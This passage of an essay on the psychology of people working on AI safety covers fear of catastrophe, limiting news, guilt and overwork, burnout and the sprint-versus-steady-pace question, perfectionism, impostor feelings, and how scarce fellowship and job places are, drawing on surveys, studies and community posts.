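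Some people resist all such advice because they think they ought to be afraid. Greenberg offers them a thought experiment from David Burns, a psychiatrist who helped popularise CBT, in which a dial sets how much fear a person feels. Burns found that patients sometimes suspected their therapists of wanting to turn it to zero, and he asked them what the right level would be. Rodriguez, who had just said that her fear seemed proportionate to the facts, immediately answered that she would turn hers far down, though not to zero. People can't set their fear just by choosing a level, but the question separates how bad a situation is from how much fear helps in dealing with it, and people often treat the two as the same.

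Limiting the news is the most concrete suggestion. Greenberg subscribes to a service that sends him one story a day, on the theory that anything less important than the day's top story can probably wait. People who work on AI need more than that, so he recommends that they choose a few trusted sources and ignore the rest. He compares this to keeping all one's tasks on a single reliable list, which lets people stop rehearsing the tasks in their heads. Having sources they trust may similarly ease the feeling that they must keep watch. A technical researcher might read one weekly newsletter and the papers her team discusses, and stay off X.

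She will still want something to do at eleven at night. Greenberg warns against replacing scrolling with work, because scrolling was an attempt to rest and work will not meet that need. A walk or a call to a friend might meet it.

To stay motivated, Rodriguez sets aside the possible futures in which she can't help, either because humanity is doomed whatever anyone does or because AI was never dangerous. She lets herself feel sad about the first kind, then acts as though her work could make a difference. This is a sound way to choose what to do, because futures in which her choices change nothing give her no reason to prefer one choice over another. Using it to form beliefs is dangerous, though, because someone who assumes that AI will advance slowly, that the leading companies will cooperate and that a favourite technique will work may be planning for a very unlikely world. If each assumption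 has a one in three chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all three are true is less than 4%.

### The replies to "Death with Dignity"

That danger was one of the main subjects of Yudkowsky's April 2022 post "Death with Dignity". He thought people facing terrible odds tended to drift into such worlds because the real one was unbearable. He also saw that accepting the odds could kill motivation, because doubling humanity's chance of survival makes little difference if it is close to zero.

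His remedy was for people to aim for "dignity", which he measured by humanity's log odds of survival. The odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving, p/(1 − p), and on a base-two log scale each doubling of the odds adds one bit. Going from 50% to 67% adds about one bit, and so does going from 0.01% to 0.02%, so a person who believes the odds are minute can still make visible progress. Bits from different people also add up. Ten of them multiply the odds by 1,024, which would raise a 0.01% chance to about 9%. But counting in bits obscures how much less the early ones add to the chance of survival. The step from 0.01% to 0.02% adds a hundredth of a percentage point, compared with 17 points for the step from 50% to 67%.

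In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish accepted the strategy but objected to its name. He pointed out that "dying with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill people ending their lives, and said it made him think of someone who was peaceful but had stopped fighting. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly identifies the cards that could still win the game, called "outs", and plays so as to be ready if one turns up. In the comments, Ladish added that a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that their motivation had suffered from Yudkowsky's constant pessimism about everyone's plans.

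Other commenters thought Ladish's phrase was risky. A card player knows what is in the deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might avoid catastrophe. Someone who believes they have found the only one may feel entitled to do something drastic. One commenter imagined a hundred people playing to their outs without shared leadership, and expected them to get in each other's way. Ladish replied that most crazy or violent plans are stupid and unlikely to work. Commenters accepted that his framing would help most readers, but worried that a few bad plans could do more harm than many good ones could repair.

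TurnTrout, another LessWrong writer, argued that no principle of rational action requires a person to be miserable because the expected future is bad. Ruby thought this sounded like a pep talk and a little like denial. Ruby had more sympathy for dignity as a motive, having cared for a wife with cancer. She survived, but at the time Ruby did many things to avoid later thinking of something else that might have helped.

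Duncan Sabien suggested that people judge themselves by whether they did the best they could, rather than by whether humanity survives. A reader named Logan found one form of this self-deceptive, perhaps because it redefines victory once victory looks impossible. Valentine, whose advice about false emergencies came up earlier, believes many people think intensely about AI to avoid noticing fear in their bodies. He tells them to gently and repeatedly return their attention to simple sensations, such as the feeling of their feet and their breathing.

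These writers disagree more about what keeps a person working than about AI. That probably varies from person to person, and the same sentence can encourage one reader and discourage another. None of them tested their advice, so a newcomer loses little by trying several approaches and dropping those that make things worse.

### Whether taking action helps

Several of Clearer Thinking's respondents wrote that their anxiety fell once they began working on the problem. A couple complained that the survey had no option for people whose mental health had improved. Greenberg connects this improvement with behavioural activation, an effective treatment for depression in which people schedule activities they used to value, even if they expect no pleasure from them. He thinks people can recover from a sense of futility this way without first deciding whether life has a point. But the respondents had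 chosen this work, and those whose anxiety it worsened may have left.

Studies of climate anxiety have much larger samples. Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. They found that 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, over 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives, and 56% agreed that humanity was doomed. Ogunbode and colleagues (2022), in *Climate anxiety, wellbeing and pro-environmental action*, analysed responses from 12,246 people in 32 countries. More anxious people had lower wellbeing in 31 of the countries. They also did more for the environment in 24 and took part in more activism in 12. People who paid more attention to information about climate change were more anxious, which is consistent with the monitoring cycle but does not prove it.

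In these surveys, the people who did most were generally not the calmest. Action may still help, because worry may drive people to act and acting may then relieve some of the worry. *Climate change anxiety and mental health* (Schwartz and colleagues, 2022) reports a study of 284 American students. Climate anxiety that interfered with a student's life tended to go with symptoms of depression, but the link was weaker among students who took part in collective action, such as campaigning with others. The link was not weaker among those who took individual action, such as saving energy at home. Acting with others may therefore matter as much as acting at all, in which case people who join an AI safety team may benefit more than those who study the subject alone. However, the study measured everything only once, so students who were less depressed may also have found it easier to join a campaign.

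Studies of nuclear fear have had similar results. In *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* (1987), a review of American research, the psychologist Susan Fiske found that most people said they seldom worried about nuclear war and did nothing about it. Anti-nuclear activists worried more, but they were also more confident that citizens could prevent it. Poikolainen and colleagues (2004) followed Finnish secondary school students for five years and found that those who had often been afraid of nuclear war had roughly twice the odds of a common mental disorder as young adults. Frequent fear may have harmed them, or it may have been an early sign of a general tendency to anxiety.

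None of these studies randomly assigned people to act or not, so they cannot show that action reduces distress. Newcomers have good reasons to work on AI safety and may well feel less helpless for doing so, but they should not count on the work to relieve their fear.

### Looking at the danger and looking away

Michelle Hutchinson's *Feelings about the end of the world* (March 2026) collects the reactions of people around her. One had a couple of months of low mood and depression when AI progressed faster than they had expected. A friend who thinks doom is likely stays calm by telling herself "we will win". Another compares his life to crossing a very high glass bridge. Usually he looks ahead and everything seems normal, but sometimes he looks down and the vertigo overwhelms him.

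Hutchinson's own fear is mostly that her son might not reach adulthood. She cried when she read AI 2027, a detailed scenario of how AI might develop. She takes comfort in knowing that he is happy and has already had some good years, and that, as a friend pointed out, AI could also greatly lengthen his life if things go well. She worries that she will break if she dwells too long on what she expects, so she lets herself look away. She sees it as her duty to help improve the world, but not to feel its sadness. She compares the danger to the sun, whose brightness one can measure with instruments without looking at it directly.

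Ruby, who also has a young child, does not want to avoid thinking about the danger. Ruby argues that someone who believes in it but never thinks about it is hardly better off than someone who does not believe in it, and suspects that humanity is in trouble because so many people believe what is comfortable. In *a defence of slowness at the end of the world*, Sarah grants much of this. She admits that living at an ordinary pace is "ultimately a form of denial" but recommends it anyway, because she can stand being out of denial for only minutes or hours at a time.

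Sarah probably concedes too much. Whether people are in denial depends on how they respond to evidence, not on how they feel. A researcher can read the new forecast, change her project because of it and then enjoy a swim without being in denial. If she leaves the forecast unread because it would upset her, and keeps a project that no longer makes sense, she has a problem even if she feels dreadful all day. Ruby similarly suggests that it is fine to set the feelings aside for a while, but not to try to avoid them in general.

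Clinical research supports the second half of that test. *Health anxiety and healthcare costs in Japanese individuals* lists both avoiding hospitals and repeatedly searching the web for reassurance as safety behaviours. Someone frightened of AI could likewise go from reading everything to reading nothing and stay just as frightened. Hutchinson avoids this because she still tries to understand how the future might go and how likely each outcome is. Reading a few fixed sources at set times would let most people avoid it too.

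The opposite objection is that fear distorts estimates of the risk. Ruby, who thinks doom very likely, admits to feeling several pressures towards pessimism. Depression seems to make all predictions gloomier. Certainty can be easier to bear than doubt, which tempts people to round a high probability up to 100%. And someone who has given up hope suffers less from the next piece of bad news. *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggests that many predictions of doom may come from a shared blind spot, in which case much of the suffering has been pointless. A sense of approaching doom is also common among people who have never studied AI risk. In a study reported in DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), a third of the Americans surveyed felt that the world would end in their lifetimes.

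This shows that feeling doomed is poor evidence of being doomed, but not that Christiano or Hubinger is wrong, since frightened people can be right and calm people have their own reasons to guess low. In practice, it is hard to tell whether the evidence has changed or only one's mood. One way to check is to write down an estimate and the reasons for it on an ordinary day, then reread the reasons before revising it on a bad night. If the estimate has doubled in a few days but the reasons are the same, the revision can probably wait until morning.

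## Guilt, overwork and burnout

A safety researcher who stays off the news for an evening may still feel she should be working. Trouble switching off was the most common problem in Clearer Thinking's survey.

People in AI safety can never finish preventing a catastrophe. Their work lacks the stopping point that most jobs have, as when a nurse hands over to the next shift or an accountant files a return. One survey respondent, quoted by 80,000 Hours, wrote that because the world's need is effectively unlimited, "no amount of work registers as enough".

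Rough arithmetic shows why an evening off can look selfish. Suppose an hour of someone's work lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. With eight billion people alive, 125 hours of work then saves one life on average, so three weeks of ordinary evenings and weekends could be worth somebody's life. The one-in-a-trillion figure is invented, but with a smaller one the calculation still would not show when to go home. It counts the fourteenth hour of the day as much as the first because it leaves out tiredness and everything else the person cares about.

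Greenberg compares guilt to a smoke detector that goes off when people feel they have broken a moral standard. He suggests they check whether they have actually done wrong by asking whether everyone who could help is really obliged to work 80 hours a week. In 80,000 Hours' *Guilt, imposter syndrome & doing good* (2025), the therapist Tim LeBon gives doing the most good possible at every moment of the day as an example of a standard nobody could meet. He thinks guilt can be quite useful but shame is worse, because people who feel it want to hide and so don't get help.

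The guilt sometimes comes partly from motives other than doing good. Rodriguez had believed that she wanted to work harder only to have more impact, but on reflection she found that she also wanted people to admire her and her manager to consider her a good student. She was also attached to the idea of being one of the few people who could make a difference. She now thinks that a few more hours a week will not decide whether things go well. Noticing these other motives may help, since wanting to be admired is a much weaker reason to give up a weekend than saving lives.

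### Motivation that carries a cost

Guilt often gets work done, so people keep using it. Someone who got better marks at school by calling herself lazy may be afraid to stop, because she has never seen what she would do without it. Greenberg borrows a distinction between "dirty fuel" and "clean fuel" from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. Dirty fuel is motivation, such as harsh self-criticism, that has psychological downsides. Many high achievers rely on it, and some eventually burn out. Clean fuel has no such downsides and may even make a person feel better. Examples include curiosity, working with a friend, a promised reward, and pleasure in the good one has already done.

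Greenberg doesn't think people can swap one motive for the other by deciding to. He suggests experimenting on small, low-stakes tasks. Rodriguez gave the example of studying a subject because she feared people would judge her for not knowing it. He told her to look for any other reason to study it. If part of the subject interests her, she can build a project around that part instead of covering everything as fast as possible. She may also find that fear was her only reason, which he considers worth knowing. The advice is sensible and easy to try, but he offers no data on how often it works.

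He also wants people to stop feeling that they need an excuse to pursue anything other than impact. His philosophy, which he calls valuism, starts from what a person values for its own sake. For most people that includes other people's welfare, but also friendship, pleasure and honesty. In his experience, the longer a person neglects a value, the more strongly they feel drawn to it, and he thinks this is one cause of burnout. To settle a conflict between values, he changes the details of the case until the answer is obvious, then works back towards the real one. A researcher would probably not miss her sister's wedding to finish a blog post, but she would probably miss an ordinary dinner to stop the release of a dangerous model. By considering the cases in between, she can learn how much weight she gives each value.

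Greenberg does not believe in objective moral truths, and a reader who thinks she has a duty to do as much good as possible may reject his argument. He answers that she still has to understand her own nature, because she will carry out her duty badly if she ignores her needs. That gives her a reason to rest, but only so that she can keep doing her duty, and no reason to see a friend on an evening when she isn't tired. Greenberg thinks people in this position start telling themselves, falsely, that they see their friends in order to be more effective.

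### How sprints turn into avoidance

Another respondent described swinging between frantic, anxious work and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating". Therapists told Rodriguez that they see this pattern more often the longer people work on these problems.

The effort–recovery model, which *Benefits of Psychological Detachment From Work* summarises, is one explanation for the first half of the cycle. Work activates a person's body and mind, and both return to their normal level during time off. If she keeps thinking about work in the evening, she recovers only partly. She starts the next day tired and has to make more effort to do the job equally well, so she has more to recover from. A researcher who feels guilty may respond to a slow day by working later, even though that is when she most needs rest.

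Avoidance can begin while someone is still at their desk. In the 2025 compilation, a former chief executive of 80,000 Hours described how he used to waste the hour before each weekly meeting with his manager. He wanted to finish three more projects in that time so he could feel good about the week. After two unproductive minutes he would worry that the whole hour was lost, which made it harder to start. It felt like trying to read difficult research papers with a lion chasing him. Once work reliably causes this feeling, putting it off brings relief, and guilt about the unfinished work then drives another burst of intense work.

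Greenberg admits that he tends to throw hours at a problem himself. In *The 12 Levers*, a book he wrote with the psychologist Jeremy Stevenson, he breaks the value a person produces into three factors:

value = time × efficiency × importance

Time is the hours worked, efficiency is the output per hour, and importance is how much the output matters by the person's own values. Going from 40 to 52 hours a week raises the product of the three by 30% if nothing else changes. If tiredness lowers efficiency by 10%, the gain shrinks to 17%, and a 23% drop cancels it. Moving to a project that matters twice as much doubles the product with no extra hours, but AI safety researchers disagree about which projects matter. Hours are the only factor anyone can count with confidence, which may be partly why people choose to work longer.

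### Evidence from employees, zookeepers and activists

Psychological detachment means mentally leaving work behind during time off. *A Meta-Analysis on Antecedents and Outcomes of Detachment from Work* (Wendsche and Lohmann-Haislah, 2017) pooled 91 samples with 38,124 employees. People who detached more in the evenings were less exhausted (a correlation of −0.36) and less fatigued (−0.42), and they slept better (0.30). These links are moderate, with detachment statistically accounting for about 13% of the differences in exhaustion.

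The results for work itself were much weaker. Detachment had a correlation of only 0.09 with how well people did their main tasks and no clear link with motivation. People who detached more were slightly less creative (−0.11). So there is decent evidence that people who detach from work feel better, but little that they get more done. These results are far too weak to justify telling a guilty colleague that rest will make up for the lost working time.

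What people think about in the evening also seems to matter. The link with exhaustion was stronger in studies of negative thoughts about work (−0.53, though from only three samples) than in studies of any thoughts about work (−0.35). In five samples, people who had more positive thoughts about work were not in a worse mood. Thinking about work in the evening is probably fine for a researcher who enjoys working through a proof, but probably not for one who keeps listing what she failed to do. Having too much to do interfered with detachment from work more than long hours did.

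None of this establishes that detachment prevents exhaustion, because exhausted people may be less able to stop thinking about work. Studies that follow people over time could help settle this, but *Longitudinal Profiles of Recovery-Enhancing Processes* describes their results as mixed.

People in AI safety also resemble workers who see their job as a calling. For *The call of the wild* (2009), Bunderson and Thompson interviewed American zookeepers and then surveyed keepers from 157 zoos. The job is dirty, repetitive and badly paid, yet according to Longreads people volunteer for years and move across the country to get it. Keepers with a stronger sense of calling found more meaning in their work. They were also more likely to see it as a moral duty and to give up pay, free time and comfort for it. In a blog post, *Do you have what it takes to find a professional calling?* (2011), Thompson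 recalled asking keepers what would make them leave the zoo. Most said nothing would, and a typical keeper would have stayed even if the zoo mistreated the animals.

Employers can easily exploit such loyalty. In *BYU researcher finds meaningful work often requires sacrifices*, a BYU News article, Thompson said that zookeepers with a stronger calling earned less, perhaps because managers knew they would not quit. The zookeepers who cared most may also have been the most willing to accept low pay. Either explanation could apply to a small safety organisation whose staff give up their weekends without objecting.

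In *It's tough hanging-up a call*, Clinton, Conway and Sturges (2016) used a survey and diaries to study how the intensity of church ministers' calling affected their rest. Among the 193 ministers, those with a more intense calling had more energy for their work. But they worked longer hours and detached less from work in the evening, and as a result they slept worse and had less energy in the morning.

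On average the benefits seem to be larger. *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) combined 201 papers covering 185,857 people. A stronger calling went with more engagement at work (correlation 0.49), more job satisfaction (0.46) and less strain (−0.23), a category that includes burnout and poor sleep. Most of the studies measured everything at one time, so they would have missed people who had already quit because their calling wore them out. Dobrow and colleagues also separated callings built on passion and enjoyment from callings built on duty and society's needs. Passion was more closely associated with pleasure and happiness, and duty with purpose and meaning. This fits Zerfas's two fuels fairly well, and suggests that someone who works on AI only out of duty can find the work deeply meaningful and still not enjoy her life much.

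Activists are closer to AI safety in their aims, but the studies of them are smaller. *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?* reports interviews in which 66% named burnout or overwork as an obstacle to staying involved. The share was 78% among those still active and 53% among those who had left. People who had left were much more likely to mention a disagreement with their organisation's mission (53% against 17%). The percentages would fit a sample of about 35 people, so they are rough, but they don't suggest that burnout is the main reason activists leave. Some interviewees blamed burnout on unreliable volunteers, whose work fell to the most committed people.

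*Burnout among disability activists in England* asked 119 people who felt at least somewhat burnt out what had caused it. Activism was the most common answer, but most people gave more than one cause, and the others included family life and paid jobs. A fellow who burns out during a hard year at home may likewise be wrong to blame AI safety work alone.

### Whether short timelines justify a sprint

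Greenberg's claim that nobody wins a race by going at maximum speed at every moment is true of a marathon, but 100-metre runners do roughly that. Someone who expects the decisive events within two years can accept everything above about exhaustion and still conclude that she should work as hard as she can now and recover afterwards, if humanity survives. This argument is serious, and whether it succeeds depends on numbers that people rarely write down.

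The numbers here are assumptions, not measurements. A steady worker produces 1.0 units a year and never burns out. A sprinter produces 1.3 units a year but runs a constant 25% yearly hazard of burning out, after which she produces nothing more. Her chance of still working after t years is e^(−0.25t), so her expected output over T years is

1.3 × (1 − e^(−0.25T)) / 0.25

The sprinter produces 1.15 over one year, against 1 for the steady worker. The steady worker overtakes her after roughly two years and two months, and over five years produces 5 to her 3.7. The table varies one assumption at a time.

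| Case | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pace | 1.00 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Sprint, permanent burnout | 1.15 | 2.05 | 3.71 |
| Sprint, burnout costs one year, then normal pace | 1.15 | 2.16 | 5.18 |
| Sprint, burnout costs one year, then 80% of normal pace | 1.15 | 2.14 | 4.89 |
| Sprint, hazard of 10% | 1.24 | 2.36 | 5.12 |
| Sprint, output of 1.1 | 0.97 | 1.73 | 3.14 |

Whether the sprinter recovers matters most over five years. If she burns out, takes a year off and then works at a normal pace for good, sprinting comes out slightly ahead. Permanent burnout is a harsh assumption, since according to *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria*, researchers usually define activist burnout as having to scale back or stop "at least temporarily". But the gentler assumption requires that she return in good shape and not start sprinting again.

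The extra output is just as uncertain. To produce 1.3, she would need to work about 52 hours a week with no loss of efficiency. If tiredness cuts her gain to 10%, she falls behind within the first year. Steady workers can burn out too, but one with a 5% yearly hazard of permanent burnout would produce 4.4 over five years, which is still more than 3.7.

Nobody knows the deadline either. If it is equally likely to come after one year or after five, the sprinter would produce 2.4 units on average and the steady worker 3. Between those two dates, she would have to be about 90% sure of the earlier one before sprinting was likely to produce more, because it gains her much less if she is right than it loses her if she is wrong. Christiano's warning of a high risk within three years comes nowhere near that level of certainty about a one-year deadline. Even if AI were certain to end all useful human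 work in exactly three years, the sprinter would produce 2.7 units and the steady worker 3.

Early work may count for more, since it can still influence how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. But even if each year's work is worth only half as much as the previous year's, the total value over five years is almost the same for the sprinter (1.37) and the steady worker (1.40). For a newcomer, later work may count for more, because someone in her first job is probably less useful now than she will be in three years. If she burned out early, she would lose those better years.

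The least realistic assumption is probably that the risk of burnout stays constant. If strain builds up as the effort–recovery model predicts, the risk is low in the first weeks of a sprint and much higher after a year. That favours short sprints for a particular purpose, such as six weeks of long days before a parliament votes on an AI bill, followed by time off. It counts against sprinting from the start of a fellowship with no date for stopping. The table also covers only work, so it leaves out the evenings a sprinter loses even if she gets as much done as someone working normal hours.

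### Savings, degrees, children and moving city

Short timelines can also change people's long-term decisions. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension*, Tobes (2024) described coming to take the danger from AI seriously. The title refers to colleagues who had already changed their plans and were not saving for retirement through a pension.

A person who skips retirement contributions can make up only part of the loss later. If a 25-year-old skips $5,000 of pension contributions in each of three years, and the money would have grown by 5% a year after inflation, she will have about $100,000 less at 65. She can replace the $15,000 later but not the years of growth. Someone who thinks there is an even chance that AI will make her savings irrelevant should still value that $100,000 at half. Retirement savings are also easier to reach than they look, since savers in the United States can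 usually withdraw them early if they pay tax and a 10% penalty. A commenter on Tobes's essay added that means tests are less likely to count retirement accounts. Skipping contributions makes AI safer only if the saver spends the money on something that helps, such as six months of living costs while she retrains.

Many universities grant leaves of absence, so a student who wins a fellowship can often try AI safety work for a term or a year and keep her place. If she withdraws instead, she may have to reapply, and an international student may lose her visa. A student who leaves close to finishing gives up a qualification to start work a few months sooner, which is a poor trade unless the job cannot wait.

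Children are the hardest case because fertility declines with age. A couple who wait two years can usually still have a child, but someone who keeps postponing may lose the chance without ever deciding against it. Having a child is also irreversible. Rodriguez chose to become a mother and says she had to grieve for the part of her that wanted to work 80-hour weeks. She felt that this part would have gone on calling her a bad person if she hadn't listened to it first. Other people can't infer from her example whether to have children themselves, but in it the wish for a child counts as a reason in its own right, without having to be justified by productivity.

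Moving to Berkeley or London is fairly easy to reverse for a single person with a short lease, but much harder for someone whose partner has given up a job to come along. A three-month visit or a remote project tests most of what a move would, with far less expense and disruption.

In each of these decisions, a person can compare what she loses if her timelines are too short with what her work gains if they are right. The gain is often smaller than she expects, and a sacrifice can feel like commitment even when it adds no useful work.

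### Stepping back

*If you are too stressed, walk away from the front lines* advises people whose stress is driving them to cram knowledge about AI to stop and leave research to others for now. It says they can still help by recruiting, raising money, talking to politicians or cooking for a researcher. A commenter doubted that research was the front line, arguing that the bottleneck was now getting the AI companies to stop. If so, a stressed researcher who moves into politics may find the pressure just as great.

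The essay also appeals to much of the same guilt it is meant to relieve. It tells readers that they are responsible for "the entire destiny of the universe" and that the cause has no use for "a broken tool". Someone already exhausted by guilt may read this as another demand. A simpler reason for them to step back is that they are suffering and are allowed to stop.

Quitting too early is also a risk. The psychiatrist Randy Nesse told 80,000 Hours that he used to encourage depressed patients never to give up on a goal. As he got older, he began asking them whether their efforts were working and whether something else might be better for them and their families. He was thinking of people such as a patient applying to medical school for the fifth time. But he noted that people who achieve great things have often failed repeatedly first, so he has no rule for when to stop.

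Tobes describes a PhD student who was frightened of AI and lonely in a lab where everyone thought the danger was science fiction. A year later he had left the PhD and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. One story proves little, and changing labs might also have helped him.

Taking a break also loses less work than it seems to. Someone with three years of useful work ahead of her loses a twelfth of it by taking three months off. If carrying on means more than a one in twelve chance of losing all three years, and the break would remove that risk, she can expect to get more done by taking it. Clearer Thinking's respondents advised newcomers to act on the first signs, such as waking up stressed, sleeping badly or caring less about the work, when a fortnight off might still be enough. Time off is harder to take on a six-month grant than with paid leave, so a grantee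 may need to ask her funder for an extension early.

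## Perfectionism, impostor feelings and the competition for posts

Grantees usually have to show their work so far to get an extension, and many keep putting that off. Some feel the work isn't good enough yet, while others fear it will reveal that they should never have had the grant.

Rodriguez and the philosopher Robert Long discussed both problems on an 80,000 Hours podcast. Rodriguez said she approached each research question believing she was dumb and knew nothing. She thought Long believed he was pretty smart and might solve the problem of consciousness in AI systems. Both found it very hard to let other people read their drafts.

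### High standards and harsh self-judgement

Perfectionism combines very high standards with harsh self-judgement when a person misses them. The standards alone need not be harmful. A researcher with high standards who finds a bug in her code the night before a deadline may be annoyed, fix it and rerun the experiment. A perfectionist may instead decide that she is too careless for research and stop showing her mentor any result she hasn't checked four times.

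Psychologists measure two parts of perfectionism separately. "Perfectionistic strivings" means aiming very high, and "perfectionistic concerns" means fear of mistakes and of other people's disapproval. In *Multidimensional Perfectionism and Burnout* (2016), Hill and Curran pooled 43 studies with almost 10,000 participants. People with stronger concerns were clearly more burnt out, while people with stronger strivings were about as burnt out as others or slightly less. This gives some hope to a researcher who fears her work will suffer if she stops berating herself. But the two traits often occur in the same people, and exhaustion may itself make people judge themselves more harshly.

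Long struggled to finish projects. Rodriguez thought it was sensible to share the result after six to twelve months of work, but Long tended to feel that a project wasn't done until he had solved the problem. He knew this was unreasonable and could have written down why, but that made little difference. He would repeatedly promise to share something in two weeks, then decide a week later that he needed another two, and Rodriguez would hold him to the original date. She guessed that fewer than 10% of the people she knows would finish and share a piece of writing as quickly as they think they should.

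People who hold back a draft lose early feedback as well as time. Rodriguez has often told herself that something had to improve before anyone saw it. Someone who does this can spend a year on a report that would have been quite different, and much better, if a colleague had commented on its direction early on. Long's remedy is to make it hard to avoid showing work to others. For one paper, he and his co-authors wrote only during video calls, so nobody could brood over a paragraph alone.

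Holding back also protects people from finding out how good they are. In 80,000 Hours' *Alex Lawsen on avoiding 10 mistakes people make*, Lawsen, a careers adviser, recalls preparing less for exams than his classmates. If he did well anyway, he could go on believing that with real effort he would have been astonishing. He sees the same habit in people who want to write for a living but keep their drafts to themselves, or post one every six months under another name. After two years they still don't know whether they are any good. He suggests a small test with a clear result, such as spending ten hours over a weekend summarising part of a field and sending the summary to a few people who know it. The test also helps people learn whether they would want to do that kind of work regularly.

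Some people never get as far as a draft because they won't commit to a project that might not be the best one available. Rodriguez went six or seven years without keeping a job for more than twelve months. She assumed her work couldn't matter much because she was the one doing it, so any other opening looked better. Experienced AI safety researchers disagree about which projects are worthwhile, so a newcomer can easily go on comparing them indefinitely. Lawsen recommends considering the options seriously once, choosing one, and treating it as a strong default for a fixed period. A fellow with twelve weeks could spend one of them choosing.

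### Impostor feelings and being new

For her report on nuclear war, Rodriguez had to estimate how many weapons a war might involve. Some strategies implied very few and others very many, so she drew a probability curve with a peak at each end. She felt terrible about not knowing that such a curve is called bimodal, even though she had good reasons for its shape.

She was right that she lacked some statistical training. The impostor feeling was her further conclusion that she shouldn't be writing the report at all. A beginner's accurate sense of being new is usually specific, such as "I have never trained a model with reinforcement learning", and she can act on it. Impostor feelings are vaguer and persist despite good evidence of competence. Someone who has taken a 30-hour course and thinks she knows far less than a researcher with ten years' experience is correct, and telling her she has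 impostor syndrome would be unhelpful.

Rodriguez got past the feeling by starting with questions so simple that she was bound to learn something, such as how many nuclear weapons existed and how many people lived in the largest cities. She explained her reasons for each number and published the model so that readers could enter their own. This meant she only had to be clear about how she had reached her estimate, not right about nuclear war, though she still hated publishing it.

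One case in the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov's post involves both impostor feelings and competition for jobs. Ezra, a recent graduate who did research on transformers (the type of neural network behind today's language models), wants to work on AI safety. Everyone at the major organisations seems to him extremely talented and superbly educated, and for a long time he is too intimidated to try. He eventually applies to several organisations, and all of them reject him. He takes an unrelated job to pay his bills, which makes him sad.

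Ezra has a distorted picture of the field because the researchers he has heard of are the famous ones. If he has read twenty of the roughly 600 technical researchers in McAleese's count, he is comparing himself with about the top 3%, and with their finished papers rather than their abandoned ones. He is right about the job market, though, where dozens of able young people apply for each position.

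Another of Ivanov's cases, an undergraduate named Dmitry, has spent all his time working on AI safety or thinking about it. He has nothing else to judge himself by, so when he burns out and can no longer work, he becomes depressed, even though he hasn't failed through carelessness or lack of talent. To someone in his position, a rejected application can feel like a judgement on their whole life.

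No one knows precisely how common impostor feelings are. *Prevalence, Predictors, and Treatment of Impostor Syndrome* (Bravata, Watts and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 62 studies with about 14,000 participants and found rates from 9% to 82%, depending largely on the questionnaire and the cut-off. The 60% in Clearer Thinking's survey falls well inside that range, so it can't show that AI safety is unusual. The most widely used questionnaire, the Clance scale, has people rate 20 statements from 1 to 5, many of them about fear of failure or of being found out. It doesn't measure competence, so an expert's groundless fears and a novice's reasonable doubts can produce the same score. This is a serious weakness in a field with so many novices.

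### How scarce the places are

Kelly Bene suspected that ordinary job insecurity explained much of the distress in AI safety, and cited several figures about fellowships as support. Some of these figures differ from those in the original sources.

The figure of about 15% for acceptance at MATS comes from a comment that its co-director, Ryan Kidd, made around 2024 in reply to Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*. He added that many of those rejected were "very proficient researchers or engineers", some with experience in AI safety, who couldn't find anything better. Another commenter there remembered the 2023 rate as about 3%. The later range of 4 to 7% comes from the summer 2025 cohort, for which MATS accepted 4.3% of the people who began an application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

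MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives a full account of the summer 2026 cohort.

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the stage of applying to particular mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Invited to a test or interview | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor's team | 189 | 8.6% |
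| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

Of the 804 people who reached the mentors, 16% received offers, so much of the apparent fall from 15% to 5% could come from counting different groups of people, though competition has also increased.

People who run research fellowships project 2,000 to 2,500 places in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of what is known about hiring in the field, repeats this projection and adds that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. McAleese counted about 1,100 full-time workers in the field, a number that had been growing by around 40% a year. At that rate the field would add about 440 posts in the following year, or roughly one for every five fellowship places. The true ratio is probably better, because some people hold two fellowships, many places are part-time, and workers who leave need replacing. Still, most fellows can't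 expect a permanent post afterwards.

Some fellows go on to another fellowship. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 fellows from nine programmes and found that 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Only 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards, which is the better measure of how many finished a programme and needed another. Among the six programmes with more than 50 fellows in the data, that share ranged from 6.9% at MATS to 20.2% at ERA. These figures are probably too low, because the data include people still on their first fellowship and fellows may leave less prestigious programmes off their profiles. But a second fellowship isn't always a sign of failure. A commenter pointed out that some people need six months to change careers rather than three.

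The most alarming figure, 17% unemployed, is also the least reliable. Bene gave it as the rate in a cohort of 18, but the cohort had 36 members, and only 18 replied when MATS contacted them about five months after the programme ended in July 2024. Three of those 18 had no paid position. With so few replies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 41%. If everyone who didn't reply had found work, the rate for the whole cohort would be 8%. MATS still considered the three cases a partial failure of its own, and it found no clear example of anyone who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so.

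The results were much better in a later survey of MATS alumni, conducted in 2025, in which all four respondents from that same cohort worked for an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that people who are doing well are more likely to respond. Neither survey can establish the true rate, but together they suggest that most fellows find work and that a noticeable minority spend months without an income.

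The insecurity is common even among people who have already won a place. Sixteen members of the 2024 cohort described their career worries near the end of the programme. At least 60% worried about competition for scarce jobs, and a similar share doubted that they were technically ready. Between 30% and 50% questioned whether they were suited to research at all. An outsider couldn't tell from these answers which doubts were impostor feelings and which were sound judgement, and the respondents may not have known either.

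### What a rejection says about an applicant

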